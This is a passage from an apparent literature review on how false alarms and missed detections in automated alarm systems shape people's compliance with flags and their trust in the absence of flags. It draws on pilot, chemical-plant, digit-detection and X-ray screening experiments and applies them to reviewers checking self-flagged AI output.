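That explanation works less well for tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false, according to Nautilus. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern states and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. People who haven't noticed that most warnings are false have no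 reason to discount them. Laboratory participants, by contrast, can experience dozens of alarms within an hour.

However, the evidence from public warnings is mixed. Nautilus also cites research linking high rates of false tornado warnings in a region to more injuries and deaths. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the warning siren went off falsely eight times in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and nobody followed him.

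A reviewer of AI output is more like the laboratory participants than the residents of tornado-prone areas. She sees many flags in a short time and learns whether each was right as soon as she checks it. But like the controller, she can often judge the flagged item for herself. The laboratory results probably apply best to her when checking is slow or when she has too little expertise to see at a glance that a flag is false.

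### Where the freed attention goes

A reviewer who ignores some of her flags saves time. She might spend it checking the unflagged items, in which case losing trust in the flags would make her more vigilant about the rest, or she might spend it on other work. Alarm experiments usually measure how often and how fast people respond to an alarm, and those measurements can't show how she used the time.

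Even in the better case, she would find fewer errors by skipping flags to check unflagged items. In the first row of the table above, she leaves 20 flags unopened, and 15 of them mark real errors. If she used the time to check 20 unflagged items at random, she would find about one error.

Experiments that give participants a second task offer some evidence on which case is more common. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a display for conflicting aircraft. Their first experiment used an alert that gave ten false alarms and missed ten of 46 conflicts. Their second used an alert with a lower threshold, which gave 16 false alarms but missed only four conflicts. Pilots complied less with the second alert and tracked better, so at least some of the attention they saved seems to have gone to tracking.

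It is less clear why the pilots tracked better, because lowering the threshold changed the rates of both false alarms and misses. They may have ignored more alerts, or they may have needed to watch the display less when the second alert was silent because it missed fewer conflicts.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found the opposite pattern with an alarm that often went off falsely but never missed a problem. Participants with this alarm tracked worse than people with a perfect alarm, even in the seconds before any alarm sounded. The researchers inferred that these participants were watching the gauge themselves instead of waiting for the alarm, although in theory they didn't need to.

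This looks like greater vigilance, but the experiment had no missed problems to find, so it could not show whether the extra watching would have caught any. Lees and Lee's simulator had the same limitation because each warning system sounded before all five events that required action. Nautilus describes an online experiment on seasonal weather forecasts that did include missed events. Participants could pay for protection over ten seasons. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts, while those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not there was a warning.

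People can buy protection against a bad season without knowing whether one will come, but reviewers who distrust unflagged text still have to find the errors in it. To test whether false flags make reviewers better or worse at this, an experimenter would have to vary the number of false flags, leave the same errors unflagged each time, and count how many of those errors reviewers found.

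## Laboratory experiments on when people trust silence

Meyer's account holds that compliance depends on precision and reliance depends on negative predictive value (NPV). If so, false flags should not affect how carefully people check unflagged items. A reviewer who reasons this way could decide that most of an AI system's flags are worthless and still, without contradicting themselves, not check the unflagged text.

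If people behaved like this, developers could remove false flags without making reviewers less careful about the errors the system misses. But if false flags also make people suspicious of unflagged text, removing them takes away a reason to check it.

### Where people look between alarms

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two simulated drone experiments at the University of Illinois with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew the drone, searched the ground for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an imperfect alarm. Those whose alarm often went off falsely handled system failures worse, and those whose alarm often missed failures did worse on their other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent of each other".

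That conclusion may be too simple. Dixon and colleagues later wrote that false alarms in these experiments appeared to affect both responses, but that the measures of the other tasks were not sensitive enough to settle the matter.

Eye-tracking measures reliance more directly, because it records whether people look at the gauges while the alarm is silent. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked the gaze of 39 student pilots, split into four groups, on similar missions. Each pilot faced ten system failures. The alarm was a sound, so pilots heard nothing from it when it did not go off. One imperfect alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

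| Alarm | Gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | First look at the gauges after an alarm, when busy | Failures detected when busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s (after the failure itself) | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s | 58% |

Pilots with a perfect alarm looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots with no alarm. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures looked at the gauges the most, but still responded promptly when it sounded. Meyer's account predicts both results.

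It does not predict what happened with the alarm that mostly gave false alarms. This alarm missed only one failure in ten, yet the pilots looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm, and nearly as much as those with no alarm. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the pilots suspicious of the system in general. But the groups were small, and the single miss may also have made the pilots look more. The extra looking didn't replace searching for ground targets, which took 56% of the pilots' gaze, compared with 59% for those with a perfect alarm.

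Looking more often at the gauges did not help the pilots find more failures. Every group found all the failures in quiet periods, but when pilots were busy inspecting a target, both groups with imperfect alarms did far worse than the group with no alarm. A reviewer's eye movements over unflagged text would therefore be weak evidence of how many errors she finds there.

Dixon and colleagues designed their own experiment, described in the previous section, to measure the other task more precisely. False alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Participants whose alarm missed 32 of 40 failures responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Those whose alarm was prone to false alarms averaged 1.69 seconds. False alarms also apparently led participants to watch the gauge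 even before any alarm sounded.

Participants may instead have watched the gauge more so that they could judge the alarm faster when it came. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so participants could expect it almost every time. Dixon and colleagues list this among three possible explanations, along with the distraction of so many alarms and the possibility that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole device. If participants were only preparing for the next alarm, the result is weak evidence about AI flags, since a reviewer has no similar reason to read unflagged pages.

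### Conflicting results from other tasks

Results from experiments with other tasks also differ on whether false alarms reduce reliance. In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice had participants search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that tended either to give false alarms or to miss weapons. Both kinds of error reduced compliance and reliance, but false alarms had a larger effect on compliance and misses had a larger effect on reliance. In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009), Rice and Hunt concluded from a target-detection task that trust involved more than one process.

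In *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011), Rice and McCarley found the same asymmetry as Dixon and colleagues. They attributed it to false alarms being easier to notice than misses, and the asymmetry shrank when the aid's false alarms no longer came as explicit messages. This explanation fits AI flags well, because reviewers also notice false flags more easily than missed errors.

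Two other experiments found no such asymmetry. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, a simulated baggage-screening experiment, people whose aid tended to miss targets responded faster to bags containing a target than people whose aid tended to give false alarms. But the two kinds of error showed no general difference in their effects on speed or accuracy.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signaling system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. The system's errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The paper reported that, as Meyer's account predicts, the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

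Chancey and Handley also asked participants how much they trusted the system. These ratings helped explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but in the main analysis they did not explain why misses reduced reliance. One component of trust did help explain reliance, but only among participants who faced higher risk. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they trust an AI system may therefore learn more about how they treat its flags than about how they treat unflagged text.

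### Changing precision while NPV stays the same

Many of these experiments compared devices that made almost only one kind of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) used cues that made both kinds, and changed their precision without changing their NPV. This experiment comes closest to showing how precise flags must be before people trust unflagged items.

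Sixty students looked at blurred images of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether a 3 was among them. Half the images contained a 3. Participants won 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. In two of the four blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") appeared before each image. The other two blocks had no cues, to measure how each participant judged the images unaided.

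In the comparison that matters here, green cues were right 90% of the time for everyone. Red cues were right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. Recall follows from these figures. If a share *x* of the images got red cues, then in the first group the images with a 3 made up

0.75*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*) = 0.5

of the total, which gives *x* = 0.615. The red cues therefore caught 0.75 × 0.615 = 0.46 out of the 0.5, or 92% of the targets. The same calculation for the second group gives 89%.

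| Per 100 images | Precision 0.75 | Precision 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Red cues | 62 | 47 |
| False red cues | 15 | 2 |
| Green cues | 38 | 53 |
| Targets missed by the cues | 4 | 5 |
| Recall | 92% | 89% |

Green cues were equally trustworthy in both groups. By Bayes' theorem, a green cue lowered the odds of a target from 1:1 to 1:9 in each, so participants should have required nine times as much evidence before reporting a 3.

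It did so only in the group with a precision of 0.95, where participants required stronger evidence after a green cue than they did without cues. In the group with a precision of 0.75, Wiczorek and colleagues found no reliance, as participants judged images with a green cue about as strictly as images with no cue. The additional false alarms are the likely reason, because recall was about the same in both groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the 0.75 group. The difference appeared early and did not change significantly between the two blocks with cues.

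Participants also gave correct answers faster with green cues, by 0.94 seconds at the higher precision and 0.42 seconds at the lower precision of 0.75. The second figure is more than twice its standard error of 0.16, so participants may still have found green cues somewhat reassuring at the lower precision. Practice could also have made them faster, because each block with cues followed one without. It is safer to conclude that false alarms weakened reliance than that they abolished it. Participants' ratings of their own confidence showed no effect of precision.

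Two further groups both had red cues with a precision of 0.90. Green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other, which corresponds to a recall of about 69% and 95%. Both groups complied with red cues to a similar extent, so the reliability of green cues did not have a corresponding effect on compliance with red cues.

If the goal is to find missed errors, the group with more false alarms behaved better, because the green cues did not make it less willing to report a 3. The participants gained nothing from this caution. In the groups where one kind of cue was right only 75% of the time, participants' sensitivity in the last block with cues was 1.46, hardly better than the 1.41 they had just achieved without cues. They would have reached 1.93 by following every cue. The precise cues were therefore more useful, but they also made people less likely to report the targets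 the cues had missed.

### Fear of missing something

People still lost trust in silence in the digit experiment, where every image came with a visible cue and a message after every answer told participants whether they were right. This suggests that the effect does not occur only because false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues propose that people may be more afraid of missing a problem than of raising a false alarm. Any loss of confidence in the device would then affect their reliance on its silence first, because that reliance exposes them to a miss.

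Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this idea with 72 students and a similar task. Participants saw each image for one second and could then give up 2 points for another three-second look. Half were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system. The other half were told they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, and their cues were two shades of blue.

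People in the cancer version took more second looks, especially with the system prone to false alarms, where they re-checked "target" and "no target" cues alike. People in the tissue version took the fewest second looks with that same system. Overall, participants re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when both kinds of cue were right 80% of the time, which is consistent with a fear of missing a target.

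False flags may thus make people more careful about unflagged items mainly when they think a missed error would be serious. If so, false flags might lead a reviewer of a medical summary to read everything, but lead a reviewer of a holiday itinerary to pay less attention to the system altogether. This is tentative because each combination of system and story had only about a dozen participants. The average number of second looks followed this pattern, but the test of whether the effect depended jointly on the story, the system and the type of cue was not statistically significant.

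### Green lights in a chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues found much less evidence that false alarms affect reliance. In their simulated chemical plant, participants did mental arithmetic while the alarm system gave each passing container a red or green light. The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 256 participants. The five groups in each experiment differed only in how many containers were bad. The table shows what each group would encounter in 100 containers.

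| Bad containers | False red lights | Precision | Bad containers given a green light | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 18 | 33 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 33 | 27 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 54 | 18 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.72 |
| 81 | 8 | 0.9 | 16 | 0.41 |

In the first experiment, the 56 participants could only send a container for rework or let it pass, and could not inspect it. Many ignored imprecise red lights, as Bliss and Getty had found in earlier alarm studies. Of the 35 people in the three groups whose red lights had a precision of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

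The same people trusted the green light. In the groups with an NPV of 0.86 or higher, every participant let at least 90% of the green-lit containers pass, even in the group where nine out of ten red lights were false. Some participants began to send green-lit containers for rework only when NPV fell below 0.80. In the group with an NPV of 0.41, two out of ten reworked nearly all of them.

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could cross-check a container, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only one red light in ten was correct, people checked nearly all the red-lit containers instead of ignoring the alarm, and they made the right decision for 98% of them. When seven red lights in ten were correct, the figure was only 82%, because participants in that group more often followed the alarm without checking.

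Being able to check also made people more sensitive to small changes in NPV. They checked practically none of the green-lit containers when the chance of one being bad was 2% (an NPV of 0.98), but about 40% when it was 7% (an NPV of 0.93). The first experiment had shown no difference between these two groups.

By a rough estimate, these participants checked more than the payoffs justified. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so discovering a bad container behind a green light was worth four points. With a 7% chance of finding one, a check gained 0.28 points on average. In the first experiment, participants in the groups with imprecise alarms had completed about 75 arithmetic orders in a 13-minute block, at 1.5 points each. At that rate, a participant could earn slightly more than one point from arithmetic in the eight seconds a check took, about four times the average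 gain from checking.

Participants also checked more often after a red light than after a green light with a similar chance of error. They almost always checked a red-lit container with a 10% chance of being bad, but checked a green-lit one with a 7% chance less than half the time. The small difference in probability hardly explains this gap. If reviewers behave the same way, they will keep checking flagged passages that are rarely wrong while skipping unflagged passages that are nearly as likely to be wrong.

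The third experiment lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. Its 60 participants checked somewhat less, and the drop was clearer for green lights. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants had the original, shorter check but also had to exchange the plant's coolant. They checked only about 9% of green-lit containers at an NPV of 0.93, down from 40%, and only about 30% at an NPV of 0.72. Some also began to ignore red lights again when precision was 0.1. By the estimate above, the extra work brought people closer to the best strategy for winning points, but it also meant they checked very few of the containers with missed problems.

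### Why the experiments disagree

Wiczorek and colleagues found that people trusted green cues only when the red cues were precise, but Manzey and colleagues found that people trusted green lights even when 90% of the red lights were false. Both results may be right, because the experiments differed in several important ways.

Most importantly, Manzey and colleagues varied precision by changing the share of bad containers, so precision and negative predictive value (NPV) moved in opposite directions. The group with the least precise red lights also had the most trustworthy green lights. If false alarms reduced trust in the green light, the high NPV could have hidden that effect. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to test whether compliance and reliance are independent.

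The share of bad containers also affects how to interpret reliance in the first experiment. When 5, 18 or 33 containers in 100 are bad, someone with no alarm should let every container pass. Participants in these groups may have trusted the green light, or they may have known that most containers were good and ignored it. The experiment had no group without an alarm, so its results cannot be used to tell which.

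The group with 54 bad containers in 100 is more informative. Without an alarm system, the best choice in this group would have been to send every container for rework. Participants reworked fewer than 10% of the containers with a green light, so they must have been relying on the light. The system's precision was 0.7 and its NPV was 0.72, both lower than in the digit experiment, where Wiczorek and colleagues found no reliance at a precision of 0.75 and an NPV of 0.90. The share of targets was almost the same in both experiments.

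The results probably differ because participants had other evidence only in the digit experiment. Those in the container experiment had only the light to go on, while those in the digit experiment could look at the image and use their own judgment if they distrusted the system. A document reviewer who knows too little about the subject to judge for herself may rely on the absence of a flag because she has nothing better.

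The experiments also differed in what participants knew about the device. Manzey and colleagues gave their participants 100 practice containers with feedback, then a table of how many red and green lights were right and wrong. Someone who has read that about one green light in 58 is wrong doesn't need to guess that rate from the number of false alarms. Participants in the digit experiment got feedback after each answer and may have formed a general impression of how good the system was. Few reviewers of AI output see a table of missed errors, so they too may judge unflagged text by the false flags they have seen.

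Both experiments also showed a green signal. People may trust an explicit green signal more easily than a lack of comment, but neither experiment compared the two.

Laboratory work does not give a general figure for how precise flags must be before people trust silence. In the digit experiment, the change occurred between a precision of 0.75 and 0.95, but this was a single task and no value in between was tested. That range may not apply to material in which errors are rare. Suppose 5% of an AI system's sentences are wrong and its flags catch only a fifth of these errors, with a precision of 0.5. An unflagged sentence then has a 96% chance of being correct (the NPV), compared with 95% if there were no flags. A reviewer who responds to NPV, as participants did in the chemical plant experiment, will see little reason to check the unflagged sentences, although they contain four fifths of the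 errors.

### Precise alarms that still miss failures

*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) tested four alarms that never went off falsely, so people always had good reason to believe a warning. The alarms differed only in how many malfunctions they missed. Sixty-five engineering students, including a group without an alarm, worked on a flight simulation in which they kept a cursor on target, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. Each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions. The alarm was a red light, and nothing appeared when it missed a malfunction.

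| Recall | Malfunctions missed by the alarm, per block | Share of these that people found | Share of all malfunctions found, if people dealt with every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 5 | 75% | 92% |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 93% |
| 88% | 2 | 58% | 95% |
| 94% | 1 | 51% | 97% |

People with the alarm that missed the most malfunctions looked at the gauges about as long as those with no alarm, and the time they spent on them increased from block to block. People with the two best alarms spent less time on the gauges throughout. As the alarm improved, people found a smaller share of the malfunctions it missed, though this trend was not statistically significant. The best alarm missed only one malfunction per block, so the 51% is based on about 39 events.

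Even if the decline is real, the better alarm more than made up for it. The last column, calculated from the other figures, rises with recall because a better alarm leaves fewer malfunctions for people to find. Onnasch and colleagues also found that every group with an alarm detected more malfunctions overall than the group without one.

The students recognized that an alarm could miss malfunctions even if it never gave a false alarm. Those with the two least sensitive alarms estimated the alarms' reliability almost exactly, at 67% and 72%. Those with the two most sensitive alarms underestimated it, for example at 87% instead of 94%. The students could learn about misses because the gauges were in front of them and a malfunction was visible for up to ten seconds. A reviewer reading an unflagged paragraph has no comparable signal that a date in it is wrong.

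## Experiments with alarms that state how likely a problem is

The alarms in the experiments so far had a single threshold, so whoever set it had to choose between many false alarms and many missed problems. A likelihood alarm display has several levels, each indicating how likely a real problem is. A self-flagging AI could work the same way by colouring each sentence, or a whole answer, according to its confidence. People might then keep believing the strong flags even if most of the weak ones were false. It is less clear how several levels would affect how people check unflagged text.

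### Several thresholds on one detector

A detector typically computes a score for each item. A two-state alarm compares the score with one threshold and discards the rest of the information in it. A likelihood alarm display compares the same score with two or more thresholds. The user therefore learns more about the score, although the detector is no better at telling good items from bad.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) and *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019), participants in the simulated chemical plant used the same detector with different sets of thresholds. The table, calculated from the experiments' settings, sorts 100 containers, 30 of them bad, by the detector's score.

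| Score | Containers | Bad ones | Share bad | Sensitive two-state alarm | Three levels | Four levels | Strict two-state alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 16 | 14 | 88% | red | red | red | red |
| High | 18 | 9 | 50% | red | yellow | amber | red |
| Low | 34 | 6 | 18% | red | yellow | yellow | green |
| Lowest | 32 | 1 | 3% | green | green | green | green |

A yellow light on the four-level display counts as a warning, but a container with a yellow light is less likely to be bad than one picked at random (18% compared with 30%). It is still almost six times as likely to be bad as a container with a green light.

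The sensitive alarm and both graded displays give a green light to the same 32 containers, so the one missed container is still among them when the alarms are divided into levels. To tell users more about the items that don't set off an alarm, a designer has to add a threshold below the old one, so that some of these items are labeled "probably fine" instead of "fine". Most of the experiments did not try this.

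### People answer strong alarms and ignore weak ones

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced alarms that state how likely a problem is in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers and deciding whether the numbers showed a signal or only noise. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was on a four-level scale, using either colour or synthetic speech. Two of the levels divided the range where a two-state alarm would have been silent. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm did not affect tracking, but it helped people make better decisions about the numbers when tracking was difficult. Wiczorek and Manzey later pointed out that the study had only four participants.

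Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, tested 30 students who flew a simulated aircraft. The students responded to engine alarms by opening a screen that showed the engines' temperature and pressure. In each half-hour session, 18 alarms were true and 82 were false. With a two-state system, all 100 looked and sounded alike. A graded system divided them into 16 "danger" alarms, of which 14 were true, and 84 "warning" alarms, of which four were true.

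| | Two-state alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms answered | 54% | 37% |
| False alarms answered | 54% | 27% |
| True alarms answered | 56% | 80% |

The students checked less with the graded alarm and found more of the real problems, especially when they were busy. If they answered all 16 "danger" alarms, they must have answered only about a quarter of the "warnings". Under the experiment's scoring rules, the best strategy was to ignore every warning, even though four of the 18 malfunctions set off warnings. Bustamante's 2005 thesis, *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, is apparently on the same 30 students. It reports that they also did better at the monitoring task as a whole with the graded alarm.

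Neither system missed a malfunction, so the students could safely ignore the engines whenever no alarm sounded. The experiment therefore could not show whether the graded alarm made them less careful at those times.

Graded alarms helped people tell true alarms from false ones when most alarms were false, but not when most were true. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, gave 40 students a similar task in which either 10% or 90% of alarms were true. They scored how well the students distinguished true alarms from false ones, with 0.5 meaning not at all. When 10% were true, the graded alarm raised the score from 0.51 to 0.77. When 90% were true, the score was 0.50 with either alarm, because nearly all the students responded to every alarm. Clark and Bustamante, too, measured only what people did after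 an alarm.

### When people treat a weak warning as silence

Wiczorek and colleagues report that in an earlier chemical plant experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, people answered about 70% of the alarms from a sensitive two-state system. With a three-level system, they answered 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the warnings. They ignored more alerts in total, but most of the ones they ignored were false.

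Some of Wiczorek and Manzey's participants could also open a picture of a container's contents before deciding. This improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm, but reduced their output in the arithmetic task only with the two-state alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey defined checking as a response to an alarm or a warning, so their measure leaves out checks made when the light was green.

Wiczorek and colleagues then compared two, three and four levels with 44 students, who saw only the lights. On average, the students repaired:

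- 38 of the 68 containers with a red light from the two-state alarm
- all 16 with a red light and 12 of the 52 with a yellow light from the three-level alarm
- all 16 with a red light, 12 of the 18 with an amber light and one of the 34 with a yellow light from the four-level alarm

The students who had four levels treated a yellow light almost exactly like a green one, so in practice they took a warning as an approval. Six of the 30 bad containers had a yellow light.

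They still made the fewest wrong decisions. Both graded alarms reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced the number of bad containers that users missed. Based on the response rates, a user would miss about 14 bad containers with the two-state alarm, 13 with the three-level alarm and 10 with the four-level alarm.

Ignoring the yellow light worked well because of the scoring. People lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed bad container, so a container was worth repairing only if it was more likely bad than good. With the three-level alarm, the best strategy was to repair only the red-lit containers, which would have led to 18 mistakes per 100 containers, the same number as the best strategy with four levels. Under these rules, the extra level offered no better strategy, but it made a good one easier to follow because people no longer had to guess which of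 52 identical warnings to believe. If missing a bad container had been 20 times as harmful as a needless repair, ignoring yellow lights would have been a serious mistake.

### A strict alarm beats the graded ones

Zirk and colleagues suspected that users of the four-level alarm had treated it as a two-state alarm with a higher threshold. To test this, they added an actual two-state alarm with a higher threshold (last column of the table) and compared all four systems in an experiment with 60 students.

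Ten of the 14 students whose alarm had four levels answered at most a tenth of the lowest warnings, and half of the 14 answered nearly all of the amber ones. But users of the strict two-state alarm let the fewest bad containers through, even though that alarm by itself missed about seven per 100 and the other systems missed about one. They acted on every red light and left every green-lit container alone, so they made exactly the same mistakes as the alarm. Users of the other systems lost more by ignoring alarms and warnings than they gained from the lower threshold.

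Zirk and colleagues' experiment seems to support giving people fewer and more precise flags, but it could not measure whether such flags make people miss more of the errors that the system leaves unflagged. The students had no way to inspect a container, so the seven bad containers behind green lights were certain to get through. A person reviewing a document can still find an error that the system missed if she reads the passage. In the digit experiment described in the previous section, people had evidence besides the cues, and more precise warnings made them less likely to report the targets that the cues had missed.

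### What pilots did when a graded alarm missed a conflict

Wickens and Colcombe come closer to measuring it. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, that compared alarm thresholds and also compared a two-state alert for conflicting aircraft with a three-level one. A red or spoken "conflict" alert meant that another aircraft would come too close, and an amber or spoken "traffic" alert marked a borderline case. The pilots could also watch the aircraft on the display.

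The middle level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, the pilots tracked slightly worse with three levels than with two. In the second, they distinguished conflicts from safe passes less well with three levels when tracking was difficult. One reason may be that the strong and middle alerts did not differ much in how often they were right. In the first experiment, 81% of the strong alerts and 48% of the middle ones marked real conflicts, compared with 88% and 5% in Bustamante and Bliss's study.

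Wickens and Colcombe estimated reliance from how long pilots took to respond to a conflict that the alert had missed, because a pilot who is waiting for the alert will notice such a conflict late. Lowering the alert threshold increased pilots' reliance on the two-state alert but slightly reduced their reliance on the three-level alert.

Frequent "maybe" alerts may keep people watching by reminding them that the system is unsure. The evidence for this is thin, because the graded alert in the second experiment missed only three conflicts per 14-minute run, and response times don't show how many of those conflicts the pilots overlooked.

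Colcombe's 2006 dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, reports four experiments on the same kind of display. Alerts with a low threshold, and so more false alarms, led to worse tracking and memory-task performance, and stating the likelihood of a problem again did not offset these costs. The later article with Wickens reports better tracking with the lower threshold, so the effect of frequent alerts on other work is uncertain. In both, adding likelihood levels did not make false alarms less disruptive.

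### Telling people how reliable the silence is

A developer could also leave the flags unchanged and tell users how reliable they are. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which reliability figure to give users. Sixty students kept a drifting circle on target while an automated detector looked for people in photographs from simulated drones. The students could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs interrupted their tracking. Each student worked with a less reliable and a more reliable detector.

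One group learned the detector's overall reliability, a second learned its precision and negative predictive value (NPV), and a third learned its recall and its correct-rejection rate, the share of harmless scenes for which it gave no alarm. The table shows how often students left the photographs unchecked when there was no alarm.

| Figures given | Less reliable detector | Left unchecked in silence | More reliable detector | Left unchecked in silence |
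|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Precision and NPV | 54% and 92% | 84% | 78% and 97% | 91% |
| Recall and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 38% | 93% and 89% | 60% |

All three groups used the same detectors. When the less reliable one gave no alarm, students who had been told that its silence was right 92% of the time skipped checking more than twice as often as students who had been told that it caught 87% of threats.

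Du and colleagues regard the second group's high reliance as the most appropriate, because it came closest to the NPV. But matching reliance to NPV is the same kind of probability matching that Bliss and colleagues found with alarms. It is no better a strategy here, because the silent trials all look alike.

The students who knew the NPV scored more points in total than those who knew the recall because they tracked better, and they detected threats about as accurately. But the accuracy figure could easily hide a loss of vigilance. The less reliable detector missed two threats in 50 trials, so a student who never checked for threats when it was silent would have lost only four percentage points of accuracy.

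The choice of which figure to publish would matter even more for an AI system that makes few errors. In the first example in this reference, 96% of unflagged items are correct and 40% of all errors are unflagged. A developer could truthfully publish either figure. If reviewers respond as the students in Du and colleagues' study did, they will check much less of the unflagged text when given the first figure than when given the second.

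### Dividing the silent items into levels

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested a display that indicated how likely a problem was, both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Six students used a system that was 70% reliable, six used one that was 80% reliable, and six used one that was 90% reliable. The two-state version labelled images "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The table shows how many of 100 images got each label, and how many of those contained one of the 30 forbidden items.

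| Label | 70% reliable: images | With forbidden item | 90% reliable: images | With forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 13 | 9 | 27 | 24 |
| Warning | 29 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Possible safe | 35 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Safe | 23 | 2 | 57 | 1 |

In theory, this is the most useful kind of grading for finding missed errors. The 90% reliable system passes 66 images and misses three forbidden items. Someone who searched only the nine images labelled "Possible safe" could find two of those three items.

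The students did not get that benefit. At 90% reliability, they distinguished dangerous bags from harmless ones much better with the two-state labels (a sensitivity of about 2.8) than with the graded ones (1.87). The system alone had a sensitivity of 2.56, so students with graded labels did worse than if they had always followed its advice. At 70% and 80%, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of label. Zhou suggests that extra labels add confusion when a system is nearly always right.

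Each group had six people, so the result needs to be replicated before others rely on it. Zhou also measured sensitivity across all images, so the drop could have come from items people missed in "Safe" bags, warnings they disbelieved, or false reports.

In interviews, students with the 70% reliable system said they felt compelled to check every "Safe" image carefully, while those with the 90% reliable system were willing to follow its advice. Zhou also tried a version that hid the "Safe" images, so nobody could check them. With the 90% reliable system, this version hid one forbidden item in ten by design. Students using that system rated the version highest on every aspect of trust, although only the difference in perceived reliability was statistically significant.

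### Errors to which the system gives no weight

Suppose the AI system in the first example adds a "slightly doubtful" level below its existing flags. It puts 150 of the 920 unflagged items there, and these contain 25 of the 40 missed errors. The remaining 770 unflagged items contain 15 errors, so the chance that an unflagged item is wrong falls from about 4% to 2%. A reviewer with limited time knows to check those 150 items next, and she will probably keep taking the original flags seriously, since people readily respond to strong alarms.

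She may not use the new level. If she treats it as the students treated the yellow light, she will check hardly any of the 150 items, and the 25 errors will stay in the document. The developer could reduce that risk by telling reviewers to check a fixed share of such items, or by explaining how often they are wrong. An explanation may not be enough, because Wiczorek and colleagues told the students the true figures and they still ignored the yellow light, which was sensible given how they earned points. Reviewers would also need a reason to care about the missed errors.

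Adding more levels to the flag would not mark the last 15 errors if the system assigns them the same confidence as its correct statements. In a trivia test by Lukas Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, for example, a graded flag based on how many repeated answers disagreed with the original would have given six of the 17 wrong answers the same rating as the answers the models reliably got right.

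## Proofreading and screening with an aid that marks only some errors

Alarm experiments mostly record how people respond to an alarm or how often they look at a gauge. Studies of proofreading and X-ray screening have counted how many of the same spelling errors or tumours people find with and without an aid. As in the review of AI output, the person can see everything the aid examined and has to decide how carefully to check the parts it didn't flag. Unlike a self-flagging AI, these aids don't mark their own errors.

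### A spelling checker that missed half the errors

In an experiment by Galletta and colleagues (2005), 65 students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it underlined. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker readers by their university admission test scores.

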